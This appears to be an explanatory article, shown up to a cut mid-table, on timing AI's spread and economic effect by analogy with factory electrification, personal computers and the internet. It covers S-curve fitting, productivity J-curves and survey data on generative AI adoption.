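# Timing AI by analogy: what electricity, streaming video, virtual reality and other technologies suggest

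## What it means to time AI by analogy

Forecasting by analogy means predicting the course of a new technology from the record of older ones. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) do this constantly, and in 2026 some presented it as a choice between two precedents. In June the marketing writer Seth Godin asked in *In its larval state*, a post on Seth's Blog, whether AI is like the web and email or more like virtual reality headsets. He recalled that thirty years earlier, most people in power had dismissed early hints of the internet's future as a toy. The headsets represent the opposite mistake of preparing for a change that does not come.

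Economists choose from a longer list of analogies. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) notes that several commentators rely on electrification, which took a long time to produce economic gains. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by a radical new technology, and to the information-technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded early. He concedes that the exercise is a little odd, since a transformative technology is by definition one nobody has seen before.

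A forecast by analogy depends heavily on which precedent the forecaster picks, and forecasters seldom explain what the two technologies have in common. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) make this complaint about culture and regulation in *AI is (not) the new*. Someone who likens AI to the printing press may mean the scale on which it spreads text, the damage it does to established authorities, or the speed of the change, and each meaning suggests a different lesson. For timing, the shared property has to be the number of years between one event and another, which requires some agreement on which events to count from.

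### Two forecasts that people run together

Comparisons with earlier technologies are used to make two separate forecasts. The first is about capability, meaning what a technology can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it. An example is when an AI system will be able to finish, unaided, a software project that takes an engineer a month. The second is about when enough people will use existing AI to change the economy. A precedent can be informative about one forecast and useless for the other. The history of factory electrification, for example, shows how long factory owners took to make good use of motors that already worked, but it doesn't help predict how soon a language model will do a month of an engineer's work.

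A forecaster can also be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about its effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay "What 2026 looks like" in 2021 and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. By their account, his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Narayanan and Kapoor are Kokotajlo's opponents in this debate, and one forecaster is a small sample, but they report that he conceded the point. They argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast, which makes sense only if the two forecasts are separate. On that view, a new model's performance, good or bad, should not change anyone's estimate of the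 economic effect very much.

### The stages and the years between them

To compare cases, a forecaster needs the same milestones in each. Four will do:

- **Demonstration**: the technology works in a laboratory or a public trial.
- **Usable product**: ordinary buyers can get a version and use it without expert help.
- **Mass adoption**: a large share of people, workers or firms use it, by a stated measure.
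- **Economic effect**: output, productivity or employment changes by enough to appear in statistics.

The number of years between any two of these is a lag, and timing a new technology by analogy means applying the old technology's lags to it.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates how long most steps in this sequence take. New research ideas, he writes, take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. His example is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, a dominant variety had emerged by 1960, and networks overtook older methods of labelling images only in 2012. Software typically takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware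 takes longer. Software is slow to spread even though copies cost nothing to make, because firms wait to see how others fare and dislike changing how they work. A technology must be deployed at scale for over fifty years to reshape the economy, a figure Brooks applies to domestic electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping.

Brooks also lists four time scales, but they do not match the four stages one for one. His second is hype, the period in which an idea goes from obscurity to the daily business press. Hype can begin before a product exists and fade before anyone adopts it, so it is better treated as running alongside the stages. His list therefore gives no figure for the step from demonstration to usable product. Brooks's earlier post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, gives one example of that step. A contribution he made to a field now central to drones and mobile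 robots took thirty years to start becoming practical.

These are an experienced engineer's rules of thumb, supported by examples he picked, and the time spans in those examples depend on where the count begins. Brooks counts 21 years for Linux, the free operating system, from its start in 1991 to its acceptance by Microsoft in 2012. Linux descends from Unix, which Bell Labs began in 1969, and counting from then gives 43 years. The problem is worse for AI. Nielsen, in *How Big Is AI?*, compares it with the web by counting from the first commercial milestones, the Mosaic browser of 1993 and ChatGPT in 2022, so that in 2026 the web is about 33 years old and commercial generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) about four. Counting from McCulloch and Pitts instead makes AI 83 years old. Both counts are correct, but the first measures the time since a usable product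 and the second the time since a research idea, so it makes no sense to compare one technology's age on the first count with another's on the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the same path into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, illustrates the terms with legal work. Creating the next large language model is invention, building it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. "Innovation" here means roughly making a usable product, which is narrower than its everyday sense. Narayanan and Kapoor also split diffusion into two steps. Individuals first have to learn to use the tool. Then organisations, business models and sometimes laws have to change, which usually requires many parties to act together and can stall for decades. Air traffic control, their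 example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan matches each step with a kind of evidence, which the table lists beside the stages.

| Stage | Narayanan's evidence | Term in the three-way split | Brooks's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Invention | 10–20 years from the research idea |
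| Usable product | Uplift studies (people's work with and without the tool) | Innovation | None |
| Mass adoption | Surveys | Diffusion | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Economic effect | Economic indicators | Diffusion | Over 50 years of deployment at scale |

Loose measurement does the most harm at the adoption stage. Narayanan's slides cite one estimate that 40% of American adults use generative AI and another that it assists with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Estimates for firms vary as widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents report that their organisation regularly uses AI somewhere, and transaction data from the financial technology company Ramp, in which 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich warns against reading such numbers as one series, because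 reported use, observed payment and financial return are different things.

AI had reached mass adoption by the autumn of 2026 on the looser measures, but its economic effect was much harder to find. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who saw no sign that AI was raising productivity growth. In November, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a similar verdict from Stanford's long-running study of AI, that the technology "is not yet paying its way". Neither observation settles which precedent is right, because a technology with a slow payoff would look the same four years after its first popular product as one with no payoff.

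### The S-curve and the ceiling nobody can see

Once a usable product exists, adoption of most successful technologies follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then rising steeply, then levelling off. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) describes the social process behind this curve in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. A few enthusiasts try the new technology and show others what it can do. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious and, where cost matters, until the price falls. Growth is slow while there are few users to learn from, and it slows again once nearly everyone who wants the technology has it.

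The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology in year t, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling where the curve flattens. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve rises. At r = 0.8 a year, the number of users grows by a factor of about 2.2 every year while the share is far below K. The midpoint t0 is when the share reaches half of K and is rising fastest. Related curves, such as the Bass model that marketers use to forecast sales, have the same general shape.

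Suppose two technologies both start at 1% with r = 0.8, but one will level off at 20% of the population and the other at 90%.

| Years since start | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 34.2% |

After two years, the shares of people using the two technologies differ by 0.6 of a percentage point. Three years later, one has more than twice as many users as the other. At a share of about 4%, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way, so a single survey of each technology at the two-year mark could easily put them in the wrong order.

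The reason is easier to see when the curve is written as a speed. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from this form, which in the symbols above is

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

The term r · y makes growth speed up as the share rises, and the bracket slows it down. The ceiling, K, appears only in the bracket, which has little effect at first. At a share of 1%, the bracket equals 0.95 for the low-ceiling technology and 0.99 for the other, so the two grow at almost the same speed. At 10%, the brackets are 0.50 and 0.89, so the low-ceiling technology grows noticeably more slowly. Early data therefore contain a lot of information about r but almost none about K.

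More early data may not help. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves in which nothing slows growth until the share reaches half the ceiling. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings coincide exactly, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Something like this can happen if early enthusiasts behave differently from the majority, because the data so far then cover only the enthusiasts.

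Forecasts based on S-curves tend to predict that growth will level off too soon. Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters who fit these curves typically place the turning point close to the present. Their best-known example is oil. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since, but production went on rising. The review *Forecasting* (2020) attributes part of the error to the fitting procedure, which makes the curve flatten as early and as low as it can, and adds that noisy data make this worse. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Fits become reliable once a curve is well advanced, but *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that forecasts are most useful early on. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023), which fits the S-curve formula to patent counts,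 also cautions that a technology may advance in several waves rather than one.

Observers have already called a ceiling on AI adoption too early at least once. In June 2025, Mousicos reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that Ramp's measure of business adoption seemed to be flattening after ten months of growth. Late that year, an article in Mint, *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, put the plateau at 40%. By September 2026 the figure was well above that, at 55.9%, although the firms in Ramp's data may have changed in between. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, which reports the new figure, Ramp's economist again suspects that adoption is at the top of the S-curve, because the share rose by only 0.62 points that month. He may be right this time. He adds that further growth would have to come from heavier use by existing customers,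 which is a separate curve with its own ceiling.

Forecasters can use analogy when a new technology has too little data to show how widely it will be adopted or how long the lags will be. They take those estimates from an older technology whose adoption has already levelled off. The forecast then depends on which older technology they choose.

### Three patterns

Some technologies spread fast once a bottleneck is removed. A bottleneck is a missing part, often outside the technology itself, that holds the technology back even though the rest works. Such a technology takes a long time to go from demonstration to usable product but then reaches mass adoption quickly, so its early years are a poor guide to its later ones. A forecaster who believes AI fits this pattern has to name the missing part and estimate when it will arrive. Streaming video is a natural case for testing the pattern because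 it needed fast home connections.

Other technologies spread slowly because users must reorganise. The product is on sale and works as promised, but most of its benefit depends on complements, the other things a buyer must build, buy or rearrange to get that benefit. Electric motors in factories are the standard example, and economists have given a similar account of computers. If AI follows this pattern, it could be impressively capable and widely adopted for many years while productivity figures stay flat. Better models would shorten that delay only where they reduce how much users must reorganise.

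Some technologies are promised long before they work. Demonstrations succeed and attract money and attention, but a product that ordinary buyers would use every day stays out of reach. Virtual reality and self-driving cars both spent decades at this stage, with different results since. Demonstrations are misleading here because they show the technology under favorable conditions, and buyers need it to work in ordinary ones. A sign that AI is in the same position would be people trying it and then giving it up. Vinsel applies a similar test to household purchases, which end up in the garage or an overfull closet if they don't work for their owners, however much they were hyped when bought.

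## Electric motors in factories

Two economic historians brought factory electrification into debates about slow-spreading technologies. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' papers and trade journals to reconstruct how American factories switched from steam to electricity between 1880 and 1930. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, applied that history to his own time, when economists could not explain why productivity figures were so poor despite a wave of inventions in microelectronics. He pointed out that electricity's effect on productivity had once been just as disappointing.

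### The dates and the numbers

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's retelling of David's paper. Devine dates Edison's first sales of electric power to 1882 and the first motor driving factory machinery to about 1883. Early motors usually delivered less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable larger ones in 1885, so 1885 is a fair date for the usable product. About 250 of his motors were running in American cities by late 1886.

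The table follows American manufacturing from there, using Devine's figures. The 1889 share is a calculation from his horsepower totals.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
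| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

For thirty years, output per hour rose slowly while output per dollar of buildings and machines fell. Both then jumped between 1919 and 1929, when factory output grew 64% while hours worked fell 5% and capital grew only 8%. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital together. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts its growth in manufacturing at 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, after which growth slowed to just under 2% a year.

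Electric motors took a little over thirty years to go from a usable product to supplying half of factory power, and the economic effect followed almost at once. Devine called this shift perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of the period.

### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The floors were stacked around the engine, and belts ran between them through holes in the ceiling that also let fire through. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the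 engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole building.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The switch let a mill draw power from a distant river, and it saved small workshops money because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. A large factory with a good steam engine gained little or nothing, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for large users.

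In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft serving one cluster of machines. The General Electric works at Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors. A department could run late without turning the shafting for the whole plant, and a breakdown stopped one group of machines instead of all of them. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the coal saved was worth less than 1% of that cost.

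The large gain came with unit drive, a motor on each machine. Machines no longer had to line up with shafts, so managers could place them in the order of the work, and parts moved only a short distance between operations. Clear ceilings let in light and made room for travelling cranes to load and unload heavy pieces. Without the belts, there was less grease and dust in the air. Each machine held its speed better, and a firm could add a department without rehanging shafts. David and Wright add that factories could now spread out on one storey in lighter buildings, since the walls no longer had to be braced to carry the transmission gear.

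In 1901, Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports on driving machinery with electric motors. The manufacturers often claimed 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The typical gain may have been smaller, since satisfied customers were probably the most likely to report their results at engineering meetings. Even so, it was far larger than the savings on coal. A locomotive builder told the same circle of engineers that he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

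Some manufacturers, then, knew where the gain lay by about 1901, and manufacturing productivity surged only two decades later.

### Why owners of working factories waited

David and Wright argue that factories electrified slowly before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked.

An old plant is worth keeping as long as its running cost is below the full cost of a new one, including construction. To use invented figures, suppose an old steam-driven factory costs $90 to run for each batch of goods, and the owner has long since paid for the building. A new electric factory would cost $75 to run, plus $20 a batch to pay off the new building and machines. Replacing the old factory would raise the cost of a batch from $90 to $95, so the owner keeps it, even though the electric one is cheaper to run. When the old building wears out, the owner has to pay for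 a new one either way. If another steam factory would also cost $20 a batch to build, its full cost would be $110 a batch, so the owner switches to electricity at $95.

A cautious owner had other reasons to hold off:

- **Power was getting cheaper.** In 1909 manufacturers generated on site the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which meant building a power plant as well as buying motors. Prices from the electric utilities fell substantially in real terms after 1914, and by 1919 the utilities supplied 57% of that capacity.
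- **The machines did not fit the motors.** Toolmakers still designed their products for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range for unit drive, and a textbook of 1928 described motors built into the machine only as a trend.
- **Unit drive cost more to install.** Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a plant needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.
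- **Experts disagreed.** A General Electric engineer was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926.

A firm building a new factory faced few of these obstacles, and electric utilities found it easier to sell to such firms than to those already generating their own power. Productivity therefore depended on how fast industry built new factories, which is one reason the investment boom of the 1920s mattered so much.

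### How much of the surge was electricity

David and Wright attribute the jump in the 1920s partly to electricity and partly to a largely independent change in the labor market. The war stopped mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914, and legislation then kept it from resuming. The hourly wage in industry after 1920 was 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Assembly lines on Ford's model were also spreading, but David and Wright count them as part of electrification because power delivered by wire suited them better.

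Several facts still point to electricity as a major cause. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Capital needed per unit of output, which had been rising for decades, fell in all but two of 17 groups, and the improvement was larger where electrification had gone further. Other countries show a similar pattern. In Japan, manufacturing productivity growth rose from 2.2% a year before 1920 to 4.3% in the 1920s and then dropped back. In Britain it rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, a much weaker surge than the American one even though the motors were the same. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American firms' long experience of high wages and to a supply of high-school graduates whom employers could easily train. A forecaster may have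 good reason to use the timing of the American surge, but predicting a surge of the same size means assuming that the labour-market conditions of the 1920s will also return.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They class AI with electricity and the internet, and their use of "normal" allows for very large effects. In his slides, Narayanan uses factory electrification as an analogy to support the step of their argument where organisations and business models must change.

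A better AI model, like a better motor, expands what is technically possible, but organisations don't see the gain until they have rebuilt their work around it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states the strong form of this claim, that improvements in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. It applies the claim even to AI systems that improve themselves, because the obstacles are outside the system and no change to its design removes them.

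Narayanan argues in his slides that slow adoption would also slow improvements in AI's capabilities, because developers have used up much of what AI can learn from text on the internet and further progress requires learning from use. Something similar happened with motors and machine tools. In 1904, one engineer complained that there would be no lasting progress until makers designed the motor and the tool for each other. That redesign had to wait until enough factories wanted such tools.

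The slides also roughly estimate that AI has raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875% so far. That range matches AI assisting with 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and saving a quarter of the time in each. The calculation leaves out any benefit from reorganising work, so it is like counting only the gain from putting an electric motor in the basement of an otherwise unchanged factory. Most of electricity's benefit came from changes that a similar calculation in 1895 would have left out.

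Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, because they think the choices of people, institutions and governments could still lead to very different futures. They say 2027 will look pretty much like 2025 but decline to describe 2035, so their near-term forecast is easy to check and their claim about decades is much harder.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists' second explanation for weak productivity in a technology's early years concerns measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, examined the conflict between high expectations of AI and poor productivity statistics. In 2021 they named the explanation the productivity J-curve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite it as showing how investment in intangible complements, such as retrained staff, redesigned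 procedures and cleaned-up data, changes the timing of measured productivity.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and moves ten workers to redesigning how the work is done. Output falls to 90 units with the same 100 workers on the payroll, so statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity. But the ten were developing a better way of working, which the statistics don't count as output. Two years later they return to their jobs, the new arrangement works, and the firm makes 120 units. Recorded productivity has risen by a third from its low point. The statistics now overstate the firm's productivity growth, because part of the gain is the return on two years of redesign. If the firm had bought a machine instead, statisticians would have counted it as capital and attributed part of the gain to it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an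 article on David's work written after his death, makes the same point about the first phase, when money and effort go into learning and output doesn't yet rise.

For a whole economy the relation is approximately

measured growth ≈ true growth − a · g(N) + b · g(S)

N is the unrecorded investment made each year, and S is the stock of unrecorded assets it has built up. Their growth rates are g(N) and g(S), a is the size of N relative to recorded output, and b is the share of income that S earns. When a technology is new, N grows quickly and S is small, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, N levels off while S keeps growing and earning income, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips below its true path and then rises above it, forming the J shape.

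The electric case fits this only in part. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, and some of that decline came from a real waste of equipment, which better accounting would not have erased. David and Wright note that under group drive, firms often added motors to the shafts and belts they already had, so they paid for two systems and kept most of the limits of the old one.

The J-curve is also easy to misuse in defense of a technology with no visible payoff, because it lets people interpret a bad figure as a sign of future growth. A forecaster who applies it to AI should be able to point to the hidden investment, such as the hours staff spend redesigning work or payments to consultants. A firm that gives its employees a chatbot and changes nothing else is making very little of this investment, so it should not expect a delayed gain.

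### Was a forty-year lag typical?

In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) compared electricity with steam and information technology. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries use them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Crafts found that all three had big effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Robotics and Innovation's *AI does not guarantee raw deal for workers, study finds* gives his upper figure for the lag as 40 years. On this reading, electricity was among the slower to pay off, and information technology, the most recent of the three, paid off sooner.

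The lags for steam and electricity also had different causes. The IMF (2025) summarises Crafts's earlier finding that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, later and by less than historians had believed. Much of this was because the industries using steam were a small share of the economy. If they make up 5% of the economy and their productivity grows by 5% a year, they add only a quarter of a percentage point to national productivity growth. The IMF adds that steam required workers to move into factories. However, Devine found that American factories already running on water power needed far less redesign for steam than for electricity, because owners put the engine where the water wheel had been. Steam's long lag is therefore weak evidence that reorganisation always takes forty years.

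According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, Crafts attributes the lag to three causes: a technology improves gradually, the equipment gets cheaper gradually, and firms need time to invest in organisational change. The first two look much weaker for AI, because models have improved quickly and a firm can subscribe for a month without buying any equipment. If AI's lag is long, the main reason will have to be the time firms need for organisational change.

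### Wiring or organisation

Before most factories could benefit from electricity, utilities had to build power stations and string lines, and manufacturers had to buy motors and often new premises. AI needs data centres and power too, but its suppliers pay for those in advance, and the product arrives on computers and phones that people already own. AI has accordingly spread faster. More than half of American businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas motors took over thirty years to supply half of factory power. The two measures aren't equivalent, since a firm counts as paying whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. The share of work hours spent using AI is closer to the share of horsepower, and the estimate in Narayanan's slides put AI roughly where motors stood in the late 1890s. That estimate is at least a year old, so the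 present share is probably higher.

The delay is usually attributed to the time factories took to reorganise, rather than to wiring. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, summarises David's study as showing that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise themselves around the dynamo. The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing two decades. Between 1909 and 1919 electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points, and productivity barely moved. Between 1919 and 1929 their share rose by another 25 points, and productivity grew by more than 5% a year. If connecting factories to electricity had been enough, the first decade should have shown a good part of the gain. Unit drive and the new layouts that came with it spread in the second decade and set it apart, although the war years distort the first decade's figures and scarce labour helped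 productivity in the second.

Wiring and organisation are harder to separate than either side suggests, because a new way of working usually meant a new building. Owners waited because their existing factories were still worth running. A company can change its approval procedures or division of tasks without replacing a building, so AI's benefits should spread considerably faster than electricity's if the pace in the 1920s depended on old factories wearing out. If the slow part was discovering what a good electric factory looked like, this difference gives no reason to expect AI to be faster.

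Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan's changeover was already more complete than America's by 1930. David and Wright attribute this speed to being a follower, who can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Britain had plenty of old factories, so old buildings cannot have been an absolute barrier once cheap power and proven designs were available. This suggests that much of the American delay came from having to work out how to use the technology. With AI, most countries are starting at about the same time, and firms have few proven designs to copy.

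Suppliers can shorten the search for productive ways to use a new technology. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because the productivity gains did not come automatically. OpenAI now sends what it calls forward deployed engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign that AI companies are starting to accept their view. It could equally mean that the delay will be shorter than the factory case implies, and shorter still if AI systems can do some of the engineers' work.

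New firms may also be the first to adopt AI, as new factories were with electric motors. Esposito and Zhang report studies that find 10 to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI is well suited to the work of founding one. Their own jobs data, which run to the first quarter of 2026, show no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their model predicts this result for a technology that spreads over several years, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

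David and Wright were wary of using their own case for prediction. They wrote that the history of the dynamo can justify saying it is too early to be disappointed in computers, but cannot show that a productivity surge must come, let alone when.

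## Personal computers and the web

David wrote his history of the electric motor to make sense of computers. Computers and the web also provide the most direct comparison for how quickly people are adopting AI. From the 1980s the US government asked workers whether they used a computer, and later whether they used the internet. Since 2024 three economists have asked nearly the same question about generative AI.

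### Asking the same question about AI

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey firm Qualtrics collects about 5,000 responses each quarter from a panel of some 15 million people who answer for a small payment. Because the panel is not a random sample of the country, the economists target their invitations by age, education, income and other traits. They also weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the large government survey used to calculate the monthly unemployment rate. People who take online surveys for money may still be more willing than most to try a chatbot, but the survey's figure for ChatGPT use agrees with one from a survey that sampled home addresses and included people without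 internet access.

The main survey question in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Anyone who answers yes counts as a user, whether they use it every hour or twice a year. A parallel question covers use outside the job. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team had copied the wording and order of the government's questions about computers and the internet, substituting generative AI.

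In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compare adoption speeds by counting from each technology's first mass-market product. For the personal computer (PC), that is the IBM PC of 1981, and for generative AI it is ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

| Quarter | Workers using generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% |
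| Q1 2025 | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5% |

The last figure, for August 2026, comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the survey's results. Use outside work started higher and grew about as fast, from roughly 40% of adults in November 2024 to 50% a year later. The share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 45% in August 2024 to 54.6% a year later and 60.8% in August 2026.

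The economists have since revised their early figures. The Decoder reported the original result for August 2024 as 28% of workers, compared with 25% for PCs three years after the IBM PC went on sale. The series now shows 33.3% for the same quarter, a revision larger than any quarter-to-quarter change in the table.

As an economics working paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC. When the journal *Management Science* published it in 2026, the abstract read "faster than", although it gave the same usage figures for late 2024.

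### Four technologies on one clock

In November 2026 Esposito and Zhang aligned the timelines of AI, the internet, the PC and electricity by counting years from each technology's first usable product. They started AI from the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019; the internet from its commercial opening in 1995; and the PC from the first mass-market models, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 of 1977. The table shows the share of workers using each technology on the job.

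| Years since first usable product | PC | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | 16% (1997) | |
| 5 | | 26% (2000) | 33% (mid-2024) |
| 6 | | 42% (2001) | |
| 7 | 25% (1984) | | 45% (mid-2026) |
| 8 | | 42% (2003) | |
| 12 | 37% (1989) | | |
| 16 | 46% (1993) | | |
| 26 | 56% (2003) | | |

Counting from GPT-2, AI has spread much faster than the PC and about as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang call that fast but not unprecedented. Both work for micro1, an AI company, which has an interest in AI looking important. But starting the count as early as GPT-2 works against that interest because it makes AI's spread look slower.

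Esposito and Zhang take the older figures from the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Their 25% for computer use at work in 1984 matches the figure Bick and colleagues used. The internet figures are harder to trust. Internet use at work jumps by 16 percentage points between 2000 and 2001, then stays flat for two years. Esposito and Zhang present all four internet figures as answers to one question, but Deming dates the government survey's internet questions to 2001. If the wording changed that year, the real rise was probably smoother, and internet use at work may have been above 26% in 2000.

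The PC probably spread more slowly than the PC column implies, because the government asked about computers in general. The 25% for 1984 would include people working at terminals connected to mainframes, which offices had installed long before 1977.

Their comparison of home use is weaker. They put AI use at 39 to 45% of adults after five or six years. Household internet access reached about that level after five years, and PC ownership after 22. But Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey gives the same figures, 39.4% originally and 45% after revision, for AI use of any kind in 2024, so the AI numbers may include people who use it only at work. The internet and PC figures also count households rather than adults, so one connection or computer covers the whole family.

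### Moving the start date

GPT-2 is a doubtful choice for the first usable product, because it was a research model and running it took some programming. ChatGPT fits much better, since it needed only a web browser. The 1977 computers arguably fit too, because shops sold them ready to use, although few offices had any reason to buy one. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Start for AI | Start for the older technology | Share of workers reached | Years for AI | Years for the older technology |
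|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | about 45% | 7 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | IBM PC, 1981 | about 45% | 3.5 | 12 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | about 45% | 3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Commercial internet, 1995 | 42% | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Commercial internet, 1995 | 42% | 3 | 6 |

AI comes out between two and four and a half times as fast as the PC, and no reasonable pair of dates makes the PC faster. The tracker's headline claim that AI needed a third of the time comes from the second row.

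Whether AI was faster than the internet depends on the start date. AI took half as long as the internet counting from ChatGPT, but slightly longer counting from GPT-2. The internet's start date is also debatable, and counting from the Mosaic browser of 1993 adds two years to its time.

The internet is also a fairer comparison for AI than the PC is. An office that wanted PCs in 1981 had to buy expensive machines and teach people to use them. By 1995 about half of workers already used a computer, so going online was a smaller step, as trying a chatbot was in 2022. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* adds that newer technologies have in general spread faster than older ones. AI's lead over the PC is therefore roughly what a forecaster should have expected, and it is weak evidence that AI is unusual.

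The timing for electricity also depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count from 1896, when a power line from Niagara Falls reached Buffalo, and find that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. If they had counted from Sprague's motor of 1885, the figure would be nineteen years.

### How much use counts as use

All these comparisons are based on one loose measure, whether a worker uses the technology at all. Stricter measures of AI use give far smaller numbers. The table combines the survey's results with two measures of firms that use any kind of AI.

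| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45.2% | May 2026 |
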